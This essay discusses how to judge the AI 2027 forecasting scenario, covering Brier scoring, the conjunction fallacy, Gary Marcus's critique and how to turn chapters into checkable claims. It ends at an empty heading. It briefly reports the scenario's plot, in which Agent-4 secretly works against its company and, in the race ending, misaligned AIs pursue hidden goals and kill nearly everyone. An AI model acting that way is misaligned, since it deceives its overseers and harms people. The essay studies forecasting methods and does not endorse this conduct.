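# How to judge AI 2027 by its early years: late events versus a wrong story

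## What AI 2027 predicted, and for when

*AI 2027* is a detailed story of one way artificial intelligence could develop from mid-2025 to the end of the decade. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published it on 3 April 2025 under the name of the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo had founded after leaving OpenAI. In the story, AI systems take over AI research during 2027, and by December one of them is superintelligent, meaning much better than the best human at every cognitive task. It is now October 2026, the period covered by the chapter called "Late 2026", so readers can compare nearly every chapter set before 2027 with what happened.

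In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 interview on the AXRP podcast, Lifland, a competitive forecaster, described how the group divided the work. Kokotajlo had the overall vision, and he, Lifland and Larsen (founder of the Center for AI Policy) worked on the content. Dean, a Harvard student, forecast computing power and security. Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rewrote the drafts to make them engaging.

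Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain in the foreword to the PDF edition that they started from the present day, wrote the period up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, and continued until they reached an ending. Each chapter therefore depends on the one before it. They scrapped their draft and started again many times. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. They state their goal as "predictive accuracy" and say the story is not a recommendation, though people disagree about whether a story can be a forecast.

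AI 2027 centers on OpenBrain, a fictional company that stands in for whichever American firm is ahead. Its models are numbered from Agent-0 in 2025 to Agent-5 in late 2027, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent. The chapters cover several months each until the end of 2026 and one month each in 2027.

### The chapters for 2025 and 2026

In AI 2027, companies in mid-2025 advertise AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, as personal assistants that can order a burrito or add up a spreadsheet. Few people use them. They bungle tasks, and the best ones cost hundreds of dollars a month. Coding agents do better and begin to change programmers' work. In the margins of the PDF edition, Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted scores of 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks on which a typical skilled non-expert scores 70%, and 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming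 problems.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain is building the world's largest data centres in late 2025, with $100 billion spent so far and 2 gigawatts of power in use. Its public model, Agent-0, took 10^27 arithmetic operations to train, 50 times as many as GPT-4, and the new data centres will allow training runs ten times larger than Agent-0's. OpenBrain finishes training an internal model, Agent-1, which is good at many things and especially at helping with AI research, as OpenBrain intended. It is also good at hacking. Competing firms are three to nine months behind.

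In the early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress 50% faster with Agent-1's help than it would without AI. This means that one week of research with AI yields as much progress as 1.5 weeks without it, counting the time that experiments take to run. The rest of the plot depends on this speed-up, called AI R&D uplift. It is smaller than coding uplift, the speed-up on coding alone. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) cites a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff reported a median coding uplift of 2x. The project infers an uplift well below 2x for AI software research as a whole, because researchers still have to wait for scarce computing power.

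OpenBrain then releases Agent-1 to the public. AI 2027 compares it to a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management. Agent-1 solves well-specified coding problems very fast but fails at long tasks, even simple ones, such as beating a video game it has not played before.

In mid-2026 ("China Wakes Up"), China has about 12% of the world's AI-relevant computing power, and its best firm is about six months behind OpenBrain. The Chinese leadership starts to nationalise AI research and builds a giant data centre beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Its intelligence agencies plan to steal OpenBrain's model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. In late 2026, OpenBrain releases Agent-1-mini, which is ten times cheaper than Agent-1. AI replaces some jobs and creates others, the market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, and 10,000 people protest against AI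 in Washington. The stock market rises 30% in 2026, and OpenBrain's revenue for the year is $35 billion.

### What the authors claimed for these chapters

Between December 2026 and January 2027 in its story, AI 2027 has a box headed "Why our uncertainty increases substantially beyond 2026". The authors call their forecast through 2026 "substantially more grounded than what follows", both because those years were nearer and because they could mostly extend straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027 on, AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, so the authors project faster progress than those trends would give. They say this kind of feedback is much harder to predict.

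AI 2027 attributes about half of ordinary AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power, and in its story AI assistance speeds up only algorithmic progress. Making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast therefore makes total progress about 1.25 times as fast (half of 1.5 plus half of 1), which would hardly show on a chart of benchmark scores. In June 2027, OpenBrain's algorithmic progress becomes 10 times as fast, which makes total progress about five times as fast. So the early chapters were meant to be unsurprising. Someone who expected AI only to keep improving at its recent speed could have written most of their technical content, but would not have written the chapters for 2027.

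The box covers some predictions for the period before 2027 better than others. The prediction that the General Secretary of the Chinese Communist Party will change his mind about AI in mid-2026 is a political guess, while those around it are extrapolated from trends.

During 2027 in the story, AI systems go from mostly doing a research engineer's job to outdoing all humans at all tasks. The authors call this roughly their median guess and think the change could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years. They are even less certain by the October 2027 chapter, where a box explains that they are guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans in most domains. They liken this to predicting the moves of a far stronger chess player.

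### The chapters for 2027

The table follows the main line of *AI 2027* from January to December 2027. The uplift figures are for OpenBrain's algorithmic progress.

| Month | What happens | AI R&D uplift |
|---|---|---|
| January | Agent-2 nearly matches the top human experts at research engineering; OpenBrain keeps it in-house | 3x |
| February | China steals Agent-2's weights | |
| March | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4x |
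| June | Most of OpenBrain's human researchers can no longer contribute usefully | 10x |
| July | OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini and announces that it has achieved AGI (artificial general intelligence) | |
| August | Milestone: superhuman AI researcher | 25x |
| September | Agent-4, of which a single copy is better at AI research than any human | 50x |
| October | A whistleblower leaks evidence that Agent-4 is working against the company; the government sets up joint oversight | |
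| November | Milestone: superintelligent AI researcher | |
| December | Milestone: artificial superintelligence | |

The dates vary slightly even within the authors' own writing, so a difference of a month or two means little. Their list of milestones puts the superhuman AI researcher in August, but the chapter named after it is set in September. Alexander's plot summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written on publication, had superintelligence arriving "by early 2028".

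The most important date in AI 2027 is March 2027, when OpenBrain's Agent-3 becomes a superhuman coder (SC), an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which AI 2027 equates with 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed. Algorithmic progress is only four times faster than it would be without AI, because experiments still need computing power and extra coding labour has diminishing returns. Takeoff, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence, lasts nine months in the scenario, from March to December 2027.

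AI 2027 used two methods to forecast a superhuman coder in March 2027. One relies on a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes at a given success rate. A model with an 80% time horizon of 30 minutes succeeds at four in five of the tasks that take a skilled person half an hour. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had found that the time horizons of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months from 2024 on. In the scenario's original wording, preserved in a copy that a user named Manuel posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2025, the horizon starts at 30 minutes, the first doubling takes four months, and each doubling is 15% easier than the last. A superhuman coder needs a horizon a bit above one year.

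It takes about 12 doublings to get from 30 minutes to a working year of 2,000 hours. At a steady four months each, they would last until the spring of 2029. If each doubling instead takes 15% less time than the one before, all 12 fit into 23 months, and 23 months from April 2025 is March 2027. By this method, then, two years of the schedule hang on the doublings getting quicker. The authors gave three grounds for expecting that:

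- For humans, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks.
- AI would automate part of the research.
- The trend since 2024 was already faster than the older one.

They later replaced the graph that went with this passage, because they had made a mistake in generating the curve.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the supplement supporting the date, also assumes that progress won't be delayed by large catastrophes, serious supply-chain disruptions, or slowdowns imposed by governments or the companies themselves.

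After October 2027 the story splits into two endings. The authors wrote the "race" ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them. In it, OpenBrain presses on, its AIs secretly pursue their own goals, and in 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company takes a safer approach to development and humans stay in control, though Lifland conceded on AXRP that this takes a good deal of luck. Both endings share every chapter up to the split, so events in 2025 or 2026 cannot directly favour one over the other.

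### Most likely is not the same as even odds

The title suggests more certainty than the authors had. Their mode, or most likely year, was 2027. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event is 50% likely to have happened, and it can fall well after the mode. Suppose someone gives 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029. The authors' own medians for the superhuman coder were also later than 2027, falling between 2028 and 2030.

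AI 2027 is set in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median forecast when the writing began, and moving the story later would have meant a great deal of rewriting. Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten that readers think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that roughly one future in five would go at least as fast. By the authors' own estimates, the 2027 milestones were more likely than not to come late.

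In its January 2026 post *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complained that newspapers had compared its old mode with a newer median, which made its change of mind look bigger than it was.

### Two questions to ask of the record

Readers can check whether events happened in the order and manner AI 2027 described, and whether they happened on time. The AI Futures Project separates these questions when it grades its own scenario. It first checks whether events are roughly on track or "veering off in a different direction entirely", and it estimates how fast events are moving relative to the scenario only if they are on track.

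Kokotajlo's earlier year-by-year scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like" (2021), contains both kinds of error, although Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, judges that it came out remarkably well. Two of the mistakes Alexander lists are about dates. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to first beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. A third is about what would happen rather than when, since the rise in AI-generated propaganda he expected did not occur.

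*AI 2027* predicted that a superhuman coder would arrive in March 2027 and make algorithmic progress about four times faster. If this happens in 2029 instead, the story will have been right and only late, but if the coder arrives in March 2027 and research hardly speeds up, the story will have been wrong.

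## Deciding whether a scenario should be scored as a forecast

Before grading *AI 2027*, a judge has to decide whether to treat it as a scenario or a forecast. People who write scenarios for companies mostly think that grading one misses the point, while people who study forecasting mostly think that a prediction nobody checks is worth very little. *AI 2027* is written as a scenario, but it was meant to predict events, so readers should grade most of its early chapters as forecasts. They can't sensibly grade the whole story as one claim, though.

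### Why scenario planners don't keep score

Companies learned scenario planning largely from the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, where Pierre Wack and Ted Newland developed it around 1970. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, wrote that forecasts had worked reasonably well in the stable 1950s and 1960s, but that from the early 1970s errors became more frequent and sometimes enormous. Forecasts that extend a trend are accurate only until the trend breaks. Wack complained, according to Cornelius, Romani and Van de Putte (2005) in *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell*, that forecasts tend to fail when people need them most, which is when a major change is coming.

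Shell's planners therefore wrote several contrasting stories at a time. Paul Schoemaker's *Scenario Planning* (1995) recommends the method to managers as a remedy for overconfidence and tunnel vision. The planner lists the trends that everyone accepts and the most important uncertainties, combines them into a handful of different futures, and checks that each one is internally consistent. Planners in this tradition usually attach no probabilities, because managers told that one story is the most likely will plan for it and forget the rest.

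Some scenario planners ask that a story be plausible rather than probable. A story is plausible if a reader can see how the world might get there from here. *Plausibility and Probability in Scenario Planning* (Ramírez and Selin, 2014) discusses the long argument among planners over which standard a scenario should meet. The standards differ because two contradictory stories can both be plausible, but they can't both be more likely than not.

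The aim was to change how managers thought. *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001), a profile of Wack, describes him struggling with that problem for 12 years at Shell. Kees van der Heijden, another Shell planner, wrote that forecasting gives people answers, whereas scenario planning had made them ask the crucial questions (quoted in WikiEducator's *A brief history*). On this view, asking whether a scenario came true somewhat misses its purpose.

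The planners' reputation complicates this, because people seem to score scenarios as forecasts when the score is good. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), Shell-style scenario planning "has never really been about predicting the future". Yet the sentence before credits Wack, Newland and their colleagues with having foreseen, to some extent, the oil crises and economic turmoil of the 1970s.

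### Why forecasters do

A forecast, in the strict sense, is a claim about the future with a probability or range attached, so that anyone can score it once the outcome is known. The usual tool is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. In its common form, the score for one forecast is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who says 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 on each.

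A forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes. If she thinks an event is 70% likely and says so, she expects to score 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she claims to be certain, she expects 0.3, because by her own estimate she has a 30% chance of getting the worst possible score of 1.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from hundreds of political experts over roughly two decades and scored them in this way. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the experts did worse on average than simple statistical rules that extended past trends. When they missed, one of their excuses was that they had been right about what would happen but wrong about when. Calling *AI 2027* right but late makes the same argument. It is sometimes true, but people can keep making it indefinitely if they never say how late is too late.

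A dated story can mislead people as easily as a percentage can. Lifland told AXRP that many readers of *AI 2027* had come to think that superhuman AI could arrive quickly, and that this was roughly what the authors had been trying to say. When a story changes what people expect and when, they have good reason to ask whether it was right. The planners' exemption from scoring makes sense for a set of four contrasting futures, because the planners never told anyone to believe one over the others.

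### Why nobody can score the whole story at once

Suppose a scenario contains 20 independent details, each with an 80% chance of coming true. The chance that all 20 come true is 0.8 to the power of 20, or about 1%, so the story as a whole is almost sure to be false even though each detail is likely.

By the same arithmetic, a good scenario gets 16 of its 20 details right on average, and between 14 and 18 right about 84% of the time. Four misses are therefore normal and don't count against the author's 80% estimate. Ten misses would, because ten or more happen less than 1% of the time if the estimate is correct.

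*AI 2027* builds each chapter on the one before, so its events are not independent. This makes the whole story more likely. If each of 20 details is 80% likely alone, but 95% likely once all the earlier ones have come true, the chance of all 20 is about 30%, compared with 1% if they were independent. It also means that misses will tend to come in groups. If the AI companies raise less money than in the scenario, their data centres and training runs will be smaller too, and a judge who marks these as three separate errors will count one mistake three times.

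The Brier score doesn't measure the quality of *AI 2027* as a whole either. Kokotajlo told the writer Jasmine Sun, in her interview *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, that the probability of literally this scenario happening was "extremely small" and shrank with every added claim. Suppose he had put it at 1%. Some detail will surely turn out false, and he would then score 0.01² = 0.0001, which is nearly perfect, even though the story didn't happen. If the judge instead treats the scenario as a prediction made with certainty, the score is 1, the worst possible.

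### Marcus's objection to vivid detail

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies' claims, thinks the scenario's detail itself does harm. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he calls the piece a work of fiction made to look like science, which relies on storytelling rather than forecasting. He complains that it describes no alternative scenarios and doesn't estimate how likely any alternative would be. He also mentions in passing the Linda experiment, in which most people judged a woman more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller.

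Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published that experiment in 1983. They told people that Linda was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, that she had studied philosophy, and that as a student she had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They then asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the feminist bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The extra detail made the description seem more likely because it fit Linda better, even though adding a detail can never raise a description's probability.

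Professionals make the same mistake. In the same paper, Tversky and Kahneman reported asking two groups at a 1982 forecasting congress about the following year. One group estimated the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The other estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break, and its estimate was about three times as high. The invasion gave a reason for the break, which made the break easier to believe. A scenario like *AI 2027* gives reasons for its events throughout, which can have the same effect.

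Schoemaker's *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993) argues that scenarios help managers partly by setting this bias against another one, overconfidence. A manager who is too sure of his own expectations may need a vivid story to take any other future seriously. This is a fair defence of scenarios when there are several and nobody infers a probability from any of them, but a poor defence of a single scenario that its authors call their best guess.

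Marcus then estimates the probability of the scenario's darker ending. He supposes that it needs eight things to happen, gives each a 5% chance, treats them as independent for simplicity, and multiplies. The result is about 4 in 100 billion, which he calls indistinguishable from zero.

He is right to multiply the probabilities, but the result depends almost entirely on the 5%, which he chose as an illustration, not an estimate. If each of the eight conditions had a 50% chance, all eight would hold 0.4% of the time. At 80% each, they would all hold 17% of the time. It is also strange to assume the conditions are independent. One is that AI becomes reliable, and another is that someone invents a new way for models to think and remember. In *AI 2027*, AI systems do much of the inventing, so reliable AI would make that invention much more likely.

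Multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's steps also gives the chance of only one route to an outcome. The chance of a superhuman coder in 2027 is the sum of the chances of every route to it, including routes nobody has written down. Marcus's argument is stronger when he turns to the appendix, which he calls thoughtful and which does give probabilities. He points out that only one of its three forecasters was even 50% confident of superhuman coding by 2027.

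His multiplication also counts both a late step and a step that never happens as zero. He says that the whole timeline moves back if one of the long shots doesn't arrive on time, and also that the whole scenario falls apart if any single step doesn't happen. But a step that arrives a year late delays the rest of the story by a year, while a step that never arrives may end it.

### Lifland's reply, and some evidence about readers

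Lifland's answer when AXRP asked how plausible AI 2027 was meant to be also works as a reply to Marcus, though it wasn't given as one. He said that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working out the details and offering specific hypotheses is worthwhile even when a particular one is unlikely. His example was the goals that the misaligned AIs end up with. He and his co-authors forced themselves to pick one answer, and he recalled giving it a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. Any other specific answer would have been unlikely too, and a vague one would have given readers nothing to disagree with.

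Lifland also explained why AI 2027 doesn't simply use the most likely event at every step. If there is a 3% chance each month of something very strange happening, a writer who always picks the most likely outcome will leave it out every month. But over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027, the chance of at least one such event is about 63%, so a story made only of likely months would be too calm. Lifland thinks AI 2027 probably should have included more strange events, though he knows that each one gives critics something to object to.

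Lifland, Kokotajlo and Marcus all accept that the exact story is very unlikely, but they disagree about whether readers will notice. Lifland said that AI 2027 has two endings partly out of worry that a single ending would make the authors look more confident than they were. Kokotajlo told Sun that a tree of scenarios would remove the illusion of certainty, and that he hoped others would write more branches.

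Tetlock's experiments suggest that adding more branches could create a different problem. He had experts on Canada and on Japan work through scenarios for those countries, splitting broad outcomes into the ways each might come about. As they imagined more ways, they rated each outcome as more likely, until the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. The flexible, self-critical thinkers he calls foxes, who were usually the better forecasters, inflated their numbers the most. A reader of five AI scenarios might stop believing that any one of them is certain and still overrate all five. The experts knew these countries well, so there's no obvious reason to expect readers of AI scenarios, or people who spend a year writing one, to do better. The remedy is to assign probabilities that add up to 100% and check them afterwards.

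### What forecasting can't yet check

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the forecasting of advanced AI for the research organisation RAND, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Language models drafted most of the text, and the human authors checked it. They point out that nobody can measure a forecaster's accuracy on artificial general intelligence, because it hasn't arrived, and that good results on short, well-defined questions may not carry over to long, fuzzy ones. Small teams build the influential models, and outsiders have rarely tried to reproduce them or find their errors. They rate predictions of specific dates as a weak signal, well below trends in computing power and investment.

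It offers less on scenarios. It reports that supporters think a scenario forces critics to say which step they find implausible, while sceptics think that steps that are each plausible can be implausible together. It cites no test of whether scenario writers predict well.

In their review, Sarma and colleagues advise policymakers to use forecasts the way planners use scenarios, as prompts for preparation, without arguing over exact probabilities. For that purpose, they say, it hardly matters whether artificial general intelligence comes in 2027 or 2030. This is reasonable advice for a government deciding whether to hire experts, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how far to trust the people who said 2027. For that reader, they suggest comparing the predictions of influential models with outcomes as the evidence comes in. The 2025 and 2026 chapters of *AI 2027* are unusually well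 suited to this comparison because they are specific and their dates have arrived.

### Which parts of *AI 2027* to score

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), a post by the AI Futures Project, calls AI 2027 "a descriptive forecast" and contrasts it with the group's next scenario, which would show what the US government ought to do. On the Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo called AI 2027 "a scenario forecast". He described it as the possible future that seemed most likely to its authors, among many, and said it would surely be wrong in a number of ways.

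Kokotajlo told Sun about an early workshop where people wrote short stories about the future of AI. Some, including him, started from the present and attached dates to events. Others wrote fiction, such as a day in someone's life in 2035 with an AI husband. Readers can check a dated timeline month by month, unlike the fiction. Kokotajlo added that people avoid writing scenarios so that nobody can criticise them later. He expected plenty of criticism in 2027 for whatever his team had got wrong, which amounts to agreeing that the scenario should be scored.

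The group also uses scenarios the way planners do. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends writing a story around a policy proposal to see where the proposal breaks. In one of the war games that the team ran while writing *AI 2027*, players used advanced AI to build working lie detectors. The team hadn't considered this possibility, and it changed everything from treaties to coups. Exercises like these are useful whether or not the story comes true. But *AI 2027* follows a single path until October 2027, so its early years can't be defended as one of several contrasting futures.

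Even so, the AI 2027 team wasn't equally committed to every detail. Lifland told AXRP that the forecasts of computing power came early and went more or less straight into the story. The forecasts of timelines and takeoff came too late to move the story's dates, and though they influenced the spacing of the milestones a little, they mostly explained the team's reasoning. The political details are weaker still. Kokotajlo told Sun that his team wasn't at all confident that J. D. Vance, who wins the 2028 election in the story, would even run. He also recalled that SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, passed in an earlier draft, which the team changed when the bill failed.

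A judge can therefore score anything AI 2027 presents as an expectation, provided events could contradict it. This includes its dated numbers for benchmark scores, spending, revenue and computing power. Most of them came without probabilities, so the Brier score doesn't apply, and the sensible measure is how far off each one was and in which direction. If AI 2027 predicted a benchmark score of 65% and the result was 60%, the prediction was close, and marking it "false" would hide that. The Brier score does fit the supplements, where forecasters gave probabilities for a superhuman coder by particular dates.

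The order of events can also be scored, regardless of the dates. AI 2027 predicts that AI will automate coding first, then the rest of AI research, and that superintelligence will follow. The mechanism, AI speeding up AI research, matters most, and a judge can check it against the uplift figures AI 2027 gives for each stage.

*AI 2027* includes some details, such as the name of the next president, only because a story needs them. These deserve little more than a note. The scenario also shouldn't be scored on whether everything in it came true. Kokotajlo and his coauthors didn't expect that when they published it in April 2025, so a reader learns nothing new from finding one false detail.

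## Turning the story into a list of checkable claims

To score *AI 2027*, someone first has to turn its prose into a list of separate claims. Several people have done this, and their lists differ so much that two careful judges could grade mostly different predictions from the same chapters. Making a list takes judgement at every step, so the list-maker should write down each decision before looking at any results.

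### Three lists from one story

The AI Futures Project used 15 quantitative predictions to grade its scenario's 2025 chapters. Seven are about computing power, and the others include SWE-bench scores, coding time horizons, revenue, company valuations and uplift. The project also went through the chapters almost sentence by sentence and gave written verdicts on the claims without numbers. Few of the 15 predictions cover the harder benchmarks the project now considers most important, because most of those didn't exist in April 2025.

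The AI 2027 Tracker has 53 predictions, including many on security and government policy. A man in Hamburg who works on AI transformation runs it independently of the scenario's authors. Each prediction has its own page with the original claim, the evidence for and against it, and what would change its status. The six statuses are confirmed, ahead, on track, behind, emerging and not yet testable. None of them means "wrong", so a prediction that will never come true can stay "behind" indefinitely. This is a serious gap when judging whether the story is late or mistaken. "Confirmed" also doesn't show whether the event came on time.

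Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* (2025) is a prediction market, where people bet play money on five questions:

- Will the leading US AI company earn $45 billion in 2026?
- Will the mainstream view of AI shift from passing hype to the next big thing?
- Will AIs be able to do everything taught by a computer science degree?
- Will there be a public model trained with 10^27 operations by the end of 2025?
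- Will the Chinese Communist Party nationalise AI research?

The market's creator left out anything outsiders can't check, such as whether OpenAI has a secret Agent-1, and also left out data centre spending and power use, doubting that anyone could assess these for private companies. As a result, Manifold has only one question on computing power, which takes up nearly half of the AI Futures Project's list. The project can publish an estimate labelled as rough, but a market has to pay out on yes or no.

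### Splitting sentences and setting some claims aside

Anyone listing the claims first needs to choose a version of the text, because the PDF and the website differ. In the *AI 2027* PDF, the US Defense Department "quietly begins contracting" OpenBrain in late 2026. On the *AI 2027* website, it is scaling up such contracts. A first contract in 2025 would be earlier than the PDF predicted, but it wouldn't tell us whether the contracts grew as the website describes.

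The next step is to split sentences into single claims. In one sentence of the mid-2025 chapter, coding AIs take instructions through Slack or Teams, make substantial code changes on their own, and sometimes save hours or even days. The AI Futures Project judged the passage "fairly accurate" because people were using agents more autonomously, but it hadn't seen especially heavy use through Slack or Teams. So the claim about autonomy was right, the claim about Slack or Teams was probably wrong, and the claim about saved time still needs evidence.

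The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own forecasts, has a similar case. It predicted that opposition to data centres would become a campaign issue and affect the 2026 election results. The first part came true, but because of the second, the report graded the whole forecast "partial". If it had split the forecast into two rows, it could have marked the first right and left the second open.

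The list can leave out details that AI 2027 includes only because a story needs them. Its margin notes identify two. One is the legal form of the Defense Department's contract, which the authors weren't at all confident in. The other is the long gap between OpenBrain's releases. The authors expected more frequent releases but skipped the smaller ones for brevity.

The list-maker should also check whether each claim was already true when *AI 2027* came out on 3 April 2025. The AI Futures Project admits that its passage on model specifications, the documents that tell a model how to behave, was already true, and calls it an easy prediction. Another example is the claim that the best agents cost hundreds of dollars a month. Its footnote gives prices from the time of writing, $200 a month for OpenAI's top plan and $500 a month for the coding agent Devin.

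Claims that were already true when AI 2027 was published can make a scorecard look much better than it is. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (mid-July 2025) describes an early tracker that reported 100% accuracy. The predictions it had resolved were obvious, very general, or already true of existing agents. Someone who expected nothing to change after April 2025 would also have got the already-true ones right. Those could still have failed, for example if prices had collapsed, but they are weak evidence that the authors can predict change. They should stay on the list, marked, but not count toward the score.

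### Attaching dates

The early chapters cover about four months each, and their headings give only "Mid 2025" or "Early 2026". In a comment on *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule*, one of the scenario's co-authors explained that the numbers referred to the end of each period, so mid-2025 meant the end of August. They admitted that the team had never made this clear and that the middle of the period was also a natural reading.

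If a predicted score arrived on 29 September 2025, it would be one month late under the first reading, having taken about 20% longer from publication than predicted. Under the second reading, it would be three months late, having taken twice as long as predicted. By the co-author's rule, the claims in the "Late 2026" chapter aren't due until 31 December 2026.

Agent-0 and Agent-1 are harder to date. One reader of the project's grading asked Kokotajlo when they were supposed to come out. The website first mentions them in the late 2025 chapter, beside a panel set to December, but a graph in circulation seemed to put them in 2026. Another reader noticed that Agent-1's 80% time horizon on the graph was between a week and a month of work, which no real model had reached, and asked how the project's claims about Agent-1 could be mostly correct.

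The story makes several claims about Agent-1. Agent-1 finishes training inside the company by the end of 2025 and reaches the public by the end of April 2026. It also has particular benchmark scores, a training run of 4 × 10^27 operations and, on the graph, a time horizon. Each of these needs its own row, since a company could release a model on time but with a much shorter time horizon.

A claim can also appear in one chapter but be about a later date. In the late 2025 chapter, OpenBrain will be able to train a model with 10^28 operations once its new data centres are running, and the tracker's maker treats this as a claim about 2027. China starts nationalising AI research in mid-2026, but the process takes a year. If Manifold's question is about whether nationalisation will be finished by the end of 2026, a yes would require more than the story predicts.

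### Naming the measure and its source

A benchmark's name isn't always enough to identify what to measure. *AI 2027* predicted 65% on OSWorld for mid-2025. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an October post, compares this with the 62% that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored in late September, and concludes that the scenario was off by weeks. But that score was on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the test. The correction raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 28% to 36% and lowered that of OpenAI's Operator from 38% to 31%.

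A commenter put the best score on the original test at about 56%. A few days after Sonnet 4.5 came out, an agent that makes ten attempts at each task scored 70% on the corrected version. So in early October 2025, the best score was about 9 points below, 3 points below or 5 points above the prediction, depending on the version of the test and the number of attempts.

The list also needs a starting value. The AI Futures Project measures progress toward the predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified from a baseline of 72%, and takes 74.5% as the best score by the due date. By that measure, models made about a fifth of the predicted gain. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* uses a baseline of around 65%, from which models made almost half of the predicted gain. Readers can't tell from AI 2027 which baseline is right, because the footnote gives no starting score for SWE-bench.

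Revenue claims need a stated unit, because a year's total revenue differs from annualised revenue, which is roughly the latest month's revenue times 12. The website has OpenBrain earning $35 billion in 2026, while the project's grading has the leading company reaching $55 billion in annualised revenue. These figures nearly agree, since annualised revenue that grows steadily from the $18 billion the project predicted for the end of 2025 to $55 billion a year later gives a total of about $33 billion for the year. The $45 billion in Manifold's question fits neither number, although its creator reread the article and decided that it meant total revenue from January to December. A company that took in $40 billion in 2026 would exceed the website's figure but fall short of Manifold's.

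Claims about the size of training runs are hard to source. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that no company had done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's by the end of 2025, but it calls its uncertainty extremely wide. At the end of that year, the creator of a Manifold market on the question was still asking traders for evidence. The list should name in advance whose estimate will count.

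### Deciding who OpenBrain is

The AI Futures Project estimates that the lead among the top American companies was zero to two months at the end of 2025, compared with three to nine months in the story. One reader objected that no company was ahead any more, since they were strong in different areas, and asked the project which company it meant.

The project seems to compare OpenBrain with different companies in different rows. It uses OpenAI for revenue and valuation, Claude Opus 4.1 for SWE-bench, and a survey of Anthropic's staff for coding uplift. This makes the predictions easier to meet, because the best of several companies will beat any one of them on most measures. It can also hide a departure from the story, in which a single company has the most money, the biggest data centres and the best coding AI. If three companies each had one of these, all three rows could be marked correct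 even though the concentration of power that drives the later plot was missing.

Manifold's creator defined OpenBrain as the leading US company at the time and decided to use AI revenue to identify it if the leader was a division of a larger firm. A stricter option is to pick one company in April 2025 and stay with it, but that would count a change of leader against the scenario, which was not meant to predict one. The best compromise is probably to use the leading company for each measure and add a separate row for whether one company leads on all of them.

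Internal models cause a similar problem. The scores that AI 2027 gives for Agent-1 could describe OpenBrain's internal model in December 2025 or the version the public could use by the end of April 2026. Outsiders can check only the public version. The gap between internal and public models is itself a claim, and the project left it out of its commentary. When a reader suggested the real gap had shrunk to about a month, an author agreed and said they had forgotten to mention it.

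### Cut-off dates

The project published its grading in February 2026 but counted only what had happened by the end of 2025. This excluded Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out in the weeks between. One author doubted that including them would have changed the result much, though nobody yet knew their time horizons.

A fixed cut-off like this is a good rule even when it leaves out something important. Benchmark records jump when a company releases a new model and then stay flat, so a judge who can choose the date can change the result. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* found OSWorld scores 20 points short in mid-July 2025, six weeks before the date the co-author later gave. Less than three months later, *Checking in on AI-2027* found the scenario nearly on time, partly because it used the corrected test.

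The list also needs a second cut-off, for evidence, because a claim due in December 2025 can take another year to grade properly. METR ran a randomised trial of early-2025 coding tools and found that experienced open-source developers took longer when they could use AI. The AI Futures Project didn't know this when it wrote AI 2027. It later lowered its estimate of uplift at the start of 2025, and its new estimate for the end of the year was about the same as its original estimate for the start.

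### Marking claims that hang together

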